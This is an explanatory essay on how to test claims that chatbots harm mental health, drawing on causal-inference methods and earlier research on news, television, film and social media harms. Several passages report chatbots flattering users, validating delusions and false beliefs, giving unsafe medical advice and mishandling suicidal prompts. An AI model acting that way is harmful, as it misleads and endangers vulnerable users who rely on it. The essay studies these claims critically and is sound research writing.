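# What interactivity adds to media-driven harm, and how causal claims about chatbots can be tested

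## What is claimed about chatbots and what would show that they cause harm

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known one is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. People use chatbots to look things up, draft emails and do tasks at work, and some also use them for comfort or company. Since ChatGPT's release, journalists, families and lawmakers have blamed chatbots for serious damage to some users' mental health.

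People have long blamed books, films, television and, more recently, social media feeds for suicide, violence and distress, and researchers have tested some of those claims well. Novels and broadcasts are passive media, meaning that their content does not depend on what the individual reader or viewer says to them. Each message from a chatbot depends on what the user has just said, and much of the present worry rests on this interactivity. Whether chatbots cause harm and whether interactivity makes that harm worse are separate questions, though people often offer evidence on one as if it settled the other.

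Four harms come up repeatedly. The most discussed is delusion, which the press calls "AI psychosis". A more careful term is AI-associated psychosis, meaning psychotic symptoms, mostly delusions, that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use. The term does not imply that the chatbot caused them. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, mentions a father of three who became convinced that he had discovered a major threat to Canadian national security. Critics often point to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The most serious allegation concerns suicide and self-harm, and at least one bereaved family has sued over it. The third harm is dependence, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the second *International AI Safety Report* as an intense emotional need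 and craving, with unhealthy submissiveness and some self-deception. The fourth is that chatbots leave people lonelier or more depressed. This claim is made most often about companion chatbots, which people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support.

There is also evidence of benefit. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness, and others in which specialist mental health chatbots led to small-to-moderate improvements in managing depression.

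About half of American adults use chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that about a quarter used a chatbot every day, including 4 percent who did so almost constantly. One in ten used chatbots for emotional support, and fewer used them for companionship. Among Americans aged 13 to 17, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 12 percent had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 16 percent for casual conversation. OpenAI alone reported more than a billion active users worldwide by July 2026 (CTV News, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*).

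With so many users, an effect too small for any one doctor to notice could still hurt a lot of people. One extra crisis a year per 100,000 users would mean 10,000 extra crises a year among a billion users. But crises also have a base rate, which is how often they would happen without chatbots. If half of all adults use chatbots, then about half of the adults who fall into crisis for unrelated reasons will be users too, and some of them will have talked to the chatbot about it. Their conversations would be painful to read even if the chatbot had made no difference.

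### What "cause" means here

A causal effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians write Y(1) for a person's outcome with the chatbot and Y(0) for the same person's outcome without it, so the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Suppose a breakdown counts as 1 and no breakdown as 0, and a woman has a breakdown after months of heavy chatbot use. If she would have stayed well without the chatbot, the effect on her is 1 − 0 = 1, and the chatbot caused the breakdown. If she would have broken down anyway, the effect is 1 − 1 = 0, whatever her chat logs contain. Nobody observes both outcomes for one person, so anyone judging a single case has to infer the missing outcome from the circumstances.

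Average effects are easier to estimate than individual ones because researchers can use different people to estimate the two means involved. The average effect in a population is the mean outcome if everybody used the chatbot minus the mean outcome if nobody did. However, an average can hide harm to individuals. Suppose that among 100,000 users, a chatbot causes a crisis for 20 people and prevents one for 20 others. The average effect is zero, even though 20 people were harmed. So a study that finds no average effect does not refute a family's belief that a chatbot harmed their son, and one true account of such harm does not show that chatbots do harm on balance.

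### Harm compared with what?

That definition is incomplete until we specify what "otherwise" means, and people who argue publicly about chatbots mostly don't. It can mean at least four things, which can lead to different conclusions about the same chatbot.

One option is to compare the user's life with the chatbot to the life they would have led without it. They might have spent the time sleeping, scrolling or calling a friend, and the size of the effect depends on which. This is the relevant comparison for someone considering banning chatbots or giving one up. It cannot isolate interactivity, because any harm found might come from the content, the time taken from other activities or the fact that the chatbot replies.

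Comparing the chatbot with a passive medium that carries the same content comes much closer to isolating the effect of interactivity. For example, one person can have a conversation with the chatbot and another can read the transcript. Both see the same words, but only the first person helped produce them. However, the transcript also fits the reader's life less well, so the comparison can mix the effect of interactivity with that of personalization, the fitting of content to facts about the user. The experiment therefore has to hold personalization constant too.

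People who discuss chatbots as therapists usually compare them with human therapists. Mills Rodrigo describes a test in which Jared Moore, a doctoral student at Stanford University, and a team gave commercial chatbots simulated mental health scenarios. The chatbots did significantly worse than human therapists, especially when the prompts suggested delusions, and they responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts only 80 percent of the time. The quality of these replies is worrying, but Moore's team did not measure what happened to any patient. The comparison also can't show what interactivity adds, because therapists answer back too. And for many people, a therapist is not the realistic alternative. Mills Rodrigo cites a government study in which 18.1 percent of American adolescents had a major depressive episode in 2023, and 40 percent of those got no treatment. For a teenager with no therapist,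 the practical question is whether a chatbot is better than nothing, which it can be even if it is worse than a therapist.

Finally, researchers can compare chatbots with different designs. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models, the programs that generate a chatbot's replies. Models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or offering unsafe medical advice. Both versions converse, so the study tests the effect of warmth, not interactivity. A comparison of designs tests interactivity only if the designs differ in how much the replies depend on the user, for example, if one version keeps track of the whole exchange and the other treats every message as the first. This kind of comparison may be the most useful to companies and regulators, because they can change a chatbot's design.

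### How a harmless chatbot can look dangerous

The cheapest way to study whether chatbots cause harm is to survey people about how much they use chatbots, then count how many of them fall into crisis. Heavy users may well do worse, but that could happen for several reasons even if the chatbot has no effect.

Selection occurs when people already at risk are more likely to use a medium, or to use it heavily. Confounding is more general and occurs when a third factor affects both use and outcome, creating a misleading association between them. A man who loses his job, for example, has more time to spend with a chatbot and more reason to despair. In reverse causation, the distress itself leads to the use. Someone who uses a chatbot at night because they are too anxious to sleep may appear in a survey as a heavy user with anxiety, even though the anxiety came first.

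An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. In a population of a million people, 5 percent are vulnerable. Vulnerable people each have a 4 percent risk of a crisis in any year, and everyone else has a 0.1 percent risk. Thirty percent of vulnerable people use a chatbot heavily, compared with 10 percent of the rest, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone.

| Group | People | Yearly risk | Crises in a year |
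|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, heavy users | 15,000 | 4% | 600 |
| Not vulnerable, heavy users | 95,000 | 0.1% | 95 |
| Vulnerable, light or no use | 35,000 | 4% | 1,400 |
| Not vulnerable, light or no use | 855,000 | 0.1% | 855 |

The 110,000 heavy users have 695 crises, a rate of 0.63 percent. The other 890,000 people have 2,255, a rate of 0.25 percent. The relative risk, the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed, is about 2.5. A journalist could truthfully report that heavy users are two and a half times as likely to have a crisis, even though every one of these crises would have happened anyway.

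The distortion can also hide a benefit. If heavy use prevented a quarter of the crises that heavy users would otherwise have had, the relative risk would still be about 1.9, and a helpful product would seem to nearly double the risk. If heavy use raised vulnerable people's risk by half, from 4 to 6 percent, the relative risk would be about 3.6. A researcher who has only the relative risk cannot tell whether heavy use prevented crises or caused them.

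Comparing heavy users with other people who are equally vulnerable removes the association. Among the vulnerable, for example, both groups have a 4 percent risk. But this works only as well as the researcher can identify who is vulnerable. If a questionnaire identifies only half of the vulnerable people, regardless of how much they use chatbots, then among those it classifies as not vulnerable, heavy users still have about 2.2 times the risk of the others.

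How much selection there is in real life is an open question. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which existing vulnerabilities tended to drive heavier use of AI. They also cite research suggesting that chatbots might amplify delusional thinking in people who are already vulnerable, so selection and a real effect could occur together. The emotional and relational harms documented in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) generally involve people who turned to a chatbot for intimacy, romance or mental health support, which is consistent with selection. The report cautiously describes the harms as "correlated with" chatbots.

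The Human Line Project, a Canadian organization, collects chat logs from people who have had delusions or psychosis connected with chatbots. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, told Mills Rodrigo that only about 5 percent of these conversations began with someone looking for therapy. This is weak evidence against selection, because a person can be vulnerable without wanting therapy, and a conversation that begins with a work task can turn personal later, a process that the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei calls "relational drift". The logs also come only from people who chose to send them in after something went wrong, and there is no comparable set from users who came to no harm.

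### Study designs that separate effect from selection

In a randomized trial, the researcher randomly assigns people to the chatbot or the alternative instead of letting them choose. This spreads vulnerable people roughly equally across both groups, along with people who have any other trait, including traits nobody thought to measure. In the invented population above, both groups would have an expected risk of about 0.3 percent, so the relative risk would be near 1 and the false alarm would disappear. Because the alternative can be any of the four comparisons, a trial is the most direct way to test interactivity.

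In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, a researcher would expect about three crises per group, far too few to show whether chatbots cause them, and no ethics board would let a trial continue until enough people had been harmed. Trials therefore mostly have to measure milder and more common outcomes, such as mood or loneliness, over weeks or months. Some participants also ignore the chatbot they were assigned to use, while others secretly use one when they were assigned not to.

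When researchers cannot run a trial, they can sometimes use a natural experiment as a rough substitute. This is an event outside users' control that changes exposure for some people and not for others. For example, a government might block a chatbot in one country, or a company's servers might fail for a day. The people who lose access did not choose to lose it, so their own vulnerability does not explain the change in exposure. The researcher still has to show that nothing else important happened to the same people at the same time.

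The standard way to analyse such an event is difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group over the same period. Suppose a region blocks a chatbot, and the share of people there reporting severe loneliness rises from 20 percent before the block to 21 percent after. In a neighbouring region with no block, it rises from 15 to 18 percent. The estimate is (21 − 20) − (18 − 15) = −2, so the block lowered severe loneliness by 2 percentage points compared with what would have happened otherwise, even though loneliness rose in both regions. Looking only at the change in the first region would suggest that the block raised loneliness by 1 point, and comparing the two regions only after the block would suggest an increase of 3 points.

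All of this assumes that without the block the first region would also have risen by 3 points, to 23 percent. Nobody can observe this. Researchers can check whether the two regions had moved in parallel for some years beforehand, which would support the assumption but not prove it. Bans and outages raise another difficulty, because taking a chatbot away from someone attached to it is different from never having offered it. The loss may hurt for a while even if the person would have been better off never starting.

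### The state of the evidence in early 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest official assessment so far of the evidence that chatbots cause harm. Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired it, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations. In February 2026, the report concluded that there was "no clear evidence that chatbot usage causes any particular mental health issue". It also noted that systematic studies were lacking and that existing research was at an early stage, with small samples and no long-term follow-up. The report found mixed results for companion chatbots. Some studies linked heavy use to more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people, while others found that chatbots eased loneliness or had no measurable effect on dependence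 or social health.

This does not show that chatbots are safe, because small, short studies would probably have led to the same verdict whether the true effect was nil or moderately bad. Part of the problem is that outside researchers can see little of how people use these systems, as Bengio and colleagues note. Mills Rodrigo puts much of the blame on deliberate secrecy by the companies that hold the records.

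## What is known about harm from books, films and television

Researchers have studied newspapers, films and broadcasts for far longer than chatbots, and they have faced the same problem of separating the effects of a medium from existing differences among the people who choose it. These media are passive, so interactivity cannot explain any harm they cause. Suicide is the outcome that researchers have studied the longest.

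### Suicide after news reports

In 1774, the German writer Johann Wolfgang von Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a novel whose hero takes his own life after the woman he loves rejects him. People soon claimed that young men were imitating him, and some countries banned the book. Researchers now call a rise in suicides after a published story of suicide the Werther effect. The evidence from Goethe's time is thin. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) mentions a "reported spike" in Germany and across Europe, but contemporaries left reports and rumours rather than counts of deaths before and after publication. The novel was also very popular, so some of the young men who died by suicide in those years would have read it even if it had no effect on them.

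The American sociologist David Phillips, who coined the term "Werther effect" in 1974, used death counts instead. He compared the number of suicides in the United States soon after a suicide made the front page of a newspaper with the number in the same month of the years before and after. Suicides rose after most of the stories, and rose more after those that got more coverage. Felton (2023), in *13 Reasons Why Probably Increased Emergency Room Visits for Self-Harm*, credits Phillips with reviving sociologists' interest in imitation, which Émile Durkheim had dismissed in 1897 as "purely psychological".

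More than 150 studies of uneven quality have examined media reports and suicide. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined the better ones into a single estimate, a method called meta-analysis. After the media reported a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the whole population rose by 13 percent over a typical follow-up of 28 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 8 to 18 percent. When reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30 percent.

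Selection cannot easily explain these figures, because the researchers compared a whole population with itself a few weeks earlier. It contained just as many vulnerable people then, so the comparison holds even though vulnerable people may well read more about celebrity deaths than others do. Some other change at the same time, such as an economic shock or the usual seasonal rise, could still distort the comparison. The rise in deaths by the celebrity's method is evidence against an economic shock, which would be unlikely to raise deaths by that method in particular. On its own, that rise could reflect people switching methods, so the rise in total deaths is the better measure of harm.

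The true average may be somewhat below 13 percent, because studies that found little or no effect seem to be missing from the published record. The estimate also falls to 10 percent if the researchers include weaker studies, or if they use only one of the three studies about the actor Robin Williams. The average combines a 17 percent rise after the deaths of entertainers with an 8 percent rise after those of other celebrities. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) used daily death counts from South Korea for 2005 to 2018 and found that suicides rose by 16.4 percent within a day of the reports. A rise this soon after the reports is less likely to be a coincidence than one measured over a longer period.

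A rise of this kind is serious for a country but too small to detect in a group of ordinary trial size. An earlier meta-analysis of ten studies, which Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite, estimated 2.6 extra suicides per million people in the month after the reports. In a country of 50 million, that would be 130 deaths. Researchers who showed the same reports to 1,000 people in a trial would expect about 0.003 extra deaths, and would almost certainly conclude that the reports were harmless. The effect is detectable only because an enormous number of people are exposed and a national register counts every death.

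Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found no clear effect of suicide coverage in general. Each additional article was associated with a 0.2 percent rise in suicides, and the confidence interval included zero. This estimate comes from only five studies, mostly with follow-up of about a day, and none of the researchers sorted articles by content. The near-zero average could therefore mean that articles have no effect, or that some do harm while others help.

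The second possibility is called the Papageno effect, a fall in suicidal thoughts or behaviour after stories in which people cope with a crisis. It is named after a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who plans to end his life until three boys remind him that he has other choices. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues say only that such stories "might help to prevent suicides", and the evidence is less developed than for the Werther effect. Guidelines for journalists nevertheless draw on both ideas. They advise against glorifying a suicide or describing the method, and recommend telling readers where to find help.

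### *13 Reasons Why* and the choice of a trend

Fiction is harder to study than news, and one television series dominates the research. On March 31, 2017, Netflix released all 13 episodes of *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenage girl's suicide and the classmates she blames for it. Suicide prevention organizations immediately objected, partly because the series showed the death in detail and portrayed asking for help as futile.

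Netflix released the series everywhere in the United States on the same day, so researchers had no unexposed region for comparison and used an interrupted time series instead. In this method, an analyst fits a statistical model to the months before an event, uses it to forecast the months after, and treats the difference between the forecast and the actual count as the effect. The forecast is an estimate of Y(0), the outcome without the event. If the forecast is too low, the analyst will find an effect that does not exist.

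Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, used monthly death rates from 2013 to 2017. They found that the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 17 was 29 percent higher in April 2017 than predicted from the earlier trend and the season. Using a second forecasting method, they estimated 195 extra suicides in this age group between April and December. They found no significant change in suicides among adults. They also checked homicides, because a general worsening of social conditions might have raised both homicides and suicides, and found no change.

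Two of their results did not fit the explanation well. They had expected the largest rise among girls, since the main character is a girl, but the rise was 35 percent among boys and a statistically uncertain 15 percent among girls. The rate was also already above the forecast in March, when the series was available for only one day.

A second team, Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues, used data going back to 1999 and a slightly wider age group, 10 to 19. They estimated 66 extra deaths among males from April to June 2017, a rise of 12 percent, and 37 among females, a rise of 22 percent. The rise among girls looks more like imitation. But both estimates are imprecise (the interval for males runs from 16 to 116 deaths) and, like the first team's, depend on a forecast.

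Daniel Romer, a media researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, thought the forecast was the problem. Suicide among young Americans had been rising since 2008, and among males aged 15 to 19 it rose by 20 percent from 2016 to 2017, more than a single series could plausibly explain. *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (Romer, 2020) used the same monthly rates but allowed the long-term rise among boys to follow a curve. Boys' suicides were still unusually high in April, but they were just as high in March, and Romer found no rise over the three months after the release.

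The estimated effect of a series on deaths can depend heavily on the shape assumed for the earlier trend. In an invented example, a country averages 100, 102, 108 and 118 deaths a month in four successive years, and 132 in the fifth, when a series comes out. A straight line fitted to the first four years gives a forecast of 122, so the series seems to have caused 10 deaths a month. But the yearly increases were 2, 6 and 10, and if they keep growing by 4, the next increase is 14 and the forecast is 132. The series then seems to have caused no deaths. Both forecasts allow for a trend, and we cannot tell from the death counts alone which trend would have continued without the series.

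Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, answered that their models had included both trend and season, whereas Romer had left out season. They also pointed out that Netflix had run trailers throughout March, that a boy in the series attempts suicide, and that Romer had reproduced the April rise they found. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"*, replied that their forecasting method assumed a straight-line trend, so its forecasts were too low when the rise was accelerating. On the trailers, he cited evidence that Twitter discussion of the series rose sharply only in April and that suicide-related Google searches had not noticeably increased before April 6.

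Romer's argument about March is stronger. If trailers alone had raised suicides as much as the series did, one would expect some sign that teenagers were paying attention to them that month. The estimate of 195 extra deaths is also weak because Bridge and colleagues place 137 of them between May and December, while Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that public interest in the series was negligible after June. Extra deaths that continue for months after interest has faded suggest that the forecast they were measured against was too low. Bridge and colleagues are right that season matters, but this does not make their result convincing. Adolescent suicides tend to rise from March to April along with the school year, and weekly counts show no distinct effect among adolescent boys once season and the longer trend are accounted for.

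Felton addressed the puzzle by studying emergency visits for self-harm instead of deaths. Teenage girls harm themselves more often than boys do but die less often, so an effect on girls might appear in hospital records but not in death records. Using a large national sample of emergency departments, Felton estimated that girls aged 10 to 19 made 1,297 more visits for self-harm in April 2017 than forecast, an excess of 14 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of such visits usually end in death. The excess lasted two months, about as long as the public interest, and Felton found no comparable rise among boys or middle-aged adults.

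Felton also tested the forecasting method on earlier months, when no effect was expected. Starting with the first half of the data, Felton forecast the next month's count, compared it with the real count, and did this for 61 months. The real count should have fallen outside the 95 percent range about three times but did so seven times, including the month of Robin Williams's death, so the ranges were somewhat too narrow. However, the count for April 2017 was further from its forecast than the count for any of the 61 earlier months. The result also did not depend on whether March was counted as part of the period before the release, which Bridge and Romer had disagreed about.

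*13 Reasons Why* probably caused a temporary rise in self-harm among girls. Whether it caused deaths is unsettled, and later summaries add less evidence than they seem to. In *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021) report an 18 percent rise in suicides after fictional portrayals. That figure comes from pooling two studies, one American and one Canadian, both about *13 Reasons Why*. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues judged the four older studies of deaths after television dramas to be at serious risk of bias, for faults such as ignoring long-term trends.

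The series may have helped some viewers too. Romer and others surveyed young people before and after the second season. Vulnerable viewers who watched all of it were less suicidal afterwards than people who had not watched. Those who stopped partway were worse off, especially if they were already vulnerable. Romer reads this as a Papageno effect among those who finished the season and a Werther effect among those who stopped. The pattern could also reflect reverse causation, since people who already felt worse would be more likely to stop watching.

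### What the time would otherwise have gone on

Whatever its content, a medium can change people's lives because time spent on it replaces other activities. This effect, called displacement, can do harm, for instance when a child watches television instead of sleeping, but it can also protect people when the activity it replaces is more harmful.

In laboratory experiments, people behave more aggressively shortly after watching violent scenes. Dahl and DellaVigna (2009), in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, tested whether violent films also increase violence outside the laboratory. They compared assaults in the United States from 1995 to 2004 on days with larger and smaller audiences for violent films. Blockbusters vary in how violent they are, and studios, rather than potential offenders, choose when to release them. For every extra million viewers of violent films, violent crime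 fell by 1.1 to 1.3 percent between 6 p.m. and midnight, and by even more between midnight and 6 a.m., after the films had ended.

Dahl and DellaVigna argue that violent films attract violent people, who cannot get into a fight in a bar while they are sitting in a cinema. The lower rate after midnight suggests that the film also kept them from riskier activities that evening, particularly drinking. The researchers found no sign of a delayed rise over the following three weeks, but they estimated only short-term effects and could not test whether years of watching violence make people more violent.

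The laboratory and field results are compatible because they compare violent films with different alternatives. A hypothetical group of 1,000 young men might commit 10 assaults on a night of drinking, 2 after watching a harmless film and 3 after watching a violent one. A psychologist who compares the two films would find that the violent content causes one extra assault. An economist who compares an evening at the violent film with a night of drinking would find that the film prevents seven.

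Displacement may also explain a surprising result about children. Television's expansion across American cities stopped between 1948 and 1952 for regulatory reasons, so cities without a station had to wait (Maclean's, *Go ahead, watch some TV*). Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007), in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, used those delays to study the effect of early viewing. The test scores came from a survey of more than 300,000 students who were 11, 14 or 17 years old in 1965 (Tonn, 2006, *Television and Achievement*).

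In a city where television arrived in 1954, the 17-year-olds had already started school by then, while the 11-year-olds had grown up with it. In a city that had television from 1948, both groups had it before they started school. If television before school harmed children, the 11-year-olds in the first city should have done worse, relative to the 17-year-olds, than those in the second city did. This difference-in-differences comparison removes the effect of permanent differences between cities, such as wealth.

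Gentzkow and Shapiro found no harm to children's test scores from television before school. Each additional year of it raised average scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, and they could rule out a loss greater than about 0.03. On an IQ-style scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, the gain is about 0.3 points and any loss would be less than half a point. The gains were largest for children from homes where English was not the main language, perhaps because television replaced time in which they heard less English.

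Television did not stunt a generation's learning as critics had feared, at least with the programmes of the 1950s. But Gentzkow and Shapiro's study provides little evidence about rarer or different harms. They did not measure distress, and a programme that badly frightened one child in 10,000 would not noticeably change an average test score.

### Effects that depend on content

A single figure for "the effect of television" mixes educational programmes such as *Sesame Street* with others that may do nothing or do harm. The American economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine studied children who were of preschool age when *Sesame Street* began. *New study finds "Sesame Street" improves school readiness* (2015) reports that those with better access to the programme did better once they started school. Earlier researchers had found that it raised preschoolers' test scores.

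Kearney and Levine also studied *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series about pregnant teenagers that the cable channel MTV first broadcast in 2009. Because the series reached the whole country at once, they compared areas where MTV was already popular with areas where it was less popular. In 2015 they estimated that the series had reduced teenage births by 4.3 percent. They also found more searches and tweets about birth control and abortion around the time of new episodes.

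Their design works only if teenage births in the two kinds of area would have moved in parallel without the programme. In *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018) argue that births would not have done so. The effect disappeared when they allowed births to follow different trends in areas with different ethnic composition or unemployment. They also ran the analysis on earlier years, as if the programme had begun then, and found an apparent effect long before the programme existed. In *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, the same economists dispute the evidence from social media. Once they included periods without new episodes, the link between the programme and searches or tweets became statistically insignificant or negative.

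Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, had answered an earlier version of the main critique. They saw no sign of diverging trends in the years they had analysed, 2005 to 2010, and argued that a false positive in one earlier period does not rule out a real break when the programme started. That is true, but the false positive does show that births in these areas could diverge for reasons unrelated to MTV. The 4.3 percent estimate is best treated as unresolved. The dispute resembles the one over *13 Reasons Why*, even though Kearney and Levine had a comparison group, because a group that would have followed a different path anyway is not much better than a bad forecast for estimating what would have happened without the programme.

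The most serious evidence about a passive medium comes from Rwanda. Before and during the 1994 genocide, the radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the country's Tutsi minority. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used village-level data to estimate how many people took part because of the broadcasts. Hills blocked the signal to some villages but not others, and the villagers had not chosen the terrain. A 2009 draft by Yanagizawa measures participation by the number of people prosecuted for genocide violence in each village.

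The final paper attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10 percent of the overall violence, to the radio station RTLM. RTLM broadcast the same words to everyone within range and could not adapt them to individual listeners. If the estimate is roughly right, a medium can contribute to violence by tens of thousands of people without conversing with them.

The Rwandan figure is also uncertain. Hills could affect violence in other ways, for example by making a village harder for militias to reach, so the comparison has to be between villages in similar terrain. The data also show where people could receive RTLM but not who listened. If few people in the covered villages listened, something else about those villages would have to explain the additional violence.

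Yanagizawa-Drott also found that the broadcasts increased militia violence in neighbouring villages, and that this indirect effect was larger than the direct one. Felton similarly raises the possibility that a girl who never watched *13 Reasons Why* might harm herself after a friend who had watched it did so. When an effect spreads like this, some of the harm falls on the comparison group, so a simple comparison of the two groups will underestimate the medium's effect.

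## What is known about harm from social media feeds

A social media feed is the stream of posts that a service such as Facebook, Instagram or TikTok shows people when they open it. Unlike a novel or a broadcast, a feed is personalized. Software chooses and orders the posts, mostly by predicting what will hold each person's attention. The feed also reacts to behaviour, so someone who lingers on videos about dieting will probably get more of them. But the software picks from existing posts and does not converse with the user. Any replies a user gets usually come from other people.

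Feeds therefore fall between broadcasts and chatbots. Even without a machine that replies to the user, they can do harm through personalization or through other people who exclude, bully or outshine the user.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the general public in September 2006. Between those dates, it admitted American colleges a few at a time, and students could join only with an email address from an admitted college. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) treated this staggered rollout as a natural experiment. They worked out when Facebook reached each of 775 colleges, partly from archived copies of its front page, and combined the dates with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of student health. They then used difference-in-differences to compare changes at colleges that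 gained access with changes over the same period at colleges whose access stayed the same.

Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to depression rising from 25 to 27 percent of students, or to about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The effect grew with longer exposure and was largest among students whose age and sex already put them at higher risk of mental illness.

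Facebook admitted selective colleges first, and their students already had worse mental health. Difference-in-differences removes a constant gap between colleges but not one that was already widening, which was the weakness in the study of MTV and teenage births. Braghieri and colleagues checked for diverging trends before Facebook arrived. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had been exposed for different lengths of time. That comparison does not assume that mental health at different colleges would have followed parallel trends, so the result is more convincing than the MTV one. It still relies on students' self-reports, and only about 37 percent of those invited answered the survey.

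The most likely mechanism is unfavourable comparison with other people. The effect was larger among students who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. These students could now see more of the social life they were missing. Students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank. There was no significant evidence that Facebook did harm by disrupting other activities.

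Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* that Facebook had no news feed during the rollout. The best evidence that social media harmed a whole community therefore comes from a simpler product than today's, without a personalized feed, and does not show whether ranking increases or reduces the harm.

### Paying people to stop

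Researchers can study Facebook's effects by paying users to stop using it. Assigning people to start is harder, because most of those who want Facebook already have it. Before the American midterm elections of 2018, Allcott, Gentzkow and two other economists asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They then randomly assigned some of those who would accept $102 or less to deactivate. Deactivation improved well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations.

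Allcott and colleagues ran a much larger version before the 2020 presidential election, in partnership with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta's researchers took part, but the company could not block publication. The trial included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Everyone had agreed to deactivate for a while, so people in the six-week group had less reason to report feeling better simply because they had given something up.

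Stopping Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Stopping Instagram improved it by 0.041, which was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes. Among women aged 18 to 24, stopping Instagram improved the index by 0.111. This fits public worries about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, so a separate trial needs to test it.

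These trials mostly compare social media with other apps rather than with life offline. Phone tracking showed that people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. As with violent films, the effect depends on what people would otherwise do with the time. Less than 1 percent of the people Meta invited ended up in the trial, which excluded anyone unwilling to leave the platform for $25 a week.

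Effects this small are hard to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations, a simple trial needs roughly 16/*d*² people in each group. An effect of 0.04 requires about 10,000 per group. Allcott and colleagues reviewed seven earlier trials of at least a week. The smallest effect was an improvement of 0.02, in a trial of 151 people. A simple trial of that size could reliably detect only effects of about 0.46 or more, which is larger than the average benefit of a psychological treatment.

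Researchers who pool the smaller trials have mostly found no clear effect. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and got an average harm of 0.088 standard deviations, which he could not distinguish from zero. In 2025 Laura Lemahieu and colleagues pooled ten trials of abstention, with 4,674 participants, and found no significant change in mood or life satisfaction. These results are compatible with a small harm as well as with none. Ferguson's average is larger than the Facebook effect in the 2020 trial.

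Meta ran its own trial, which Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes from documents that American school districts obtained by suing the company. In a project code-named Mercury, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to test the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filing, Meta then stopped further work and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings, while a staff member privately insisted that the result was valid.

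Meta's objection is reasonable in principle. People who have read that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and participants know whether they have quit. The published trials have the same problem, though, and researchers can reduce it by having the comparison group quit briefly too. Meta's result points in the same direction as the results of those trials. It matters mainly because it shows that a company had experimental evidence of harm and kept it private. It adds little to estimates of the effect's size, because the public knows it mainly through passages that the plaintiffs' lawyers chose to quote.

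### The dispute over adolescents

The most heated debate is about teenagers, whom none of the large trials included. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause of a collapse in adolescent mental health. The psychologist Jean Twenge had made a similar case since 2017. Both rely heavily on the fact that depression among young Americans rose steeply as these technologies spread. Braghieri and colleagues cite an 83 percent rise between 2008 and 2018 in the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year.

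Timing alone is weak evidence, since many other things changed in those years. The experiments allow a rough check on how much social media could explain. Braghieri and colleagues estimate, under what they call relatively strong assumptions, that Facebook's introduction accounts for about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. That would be a serious harm, but about three-quarters of the rise would have other causes, which might include later social media.

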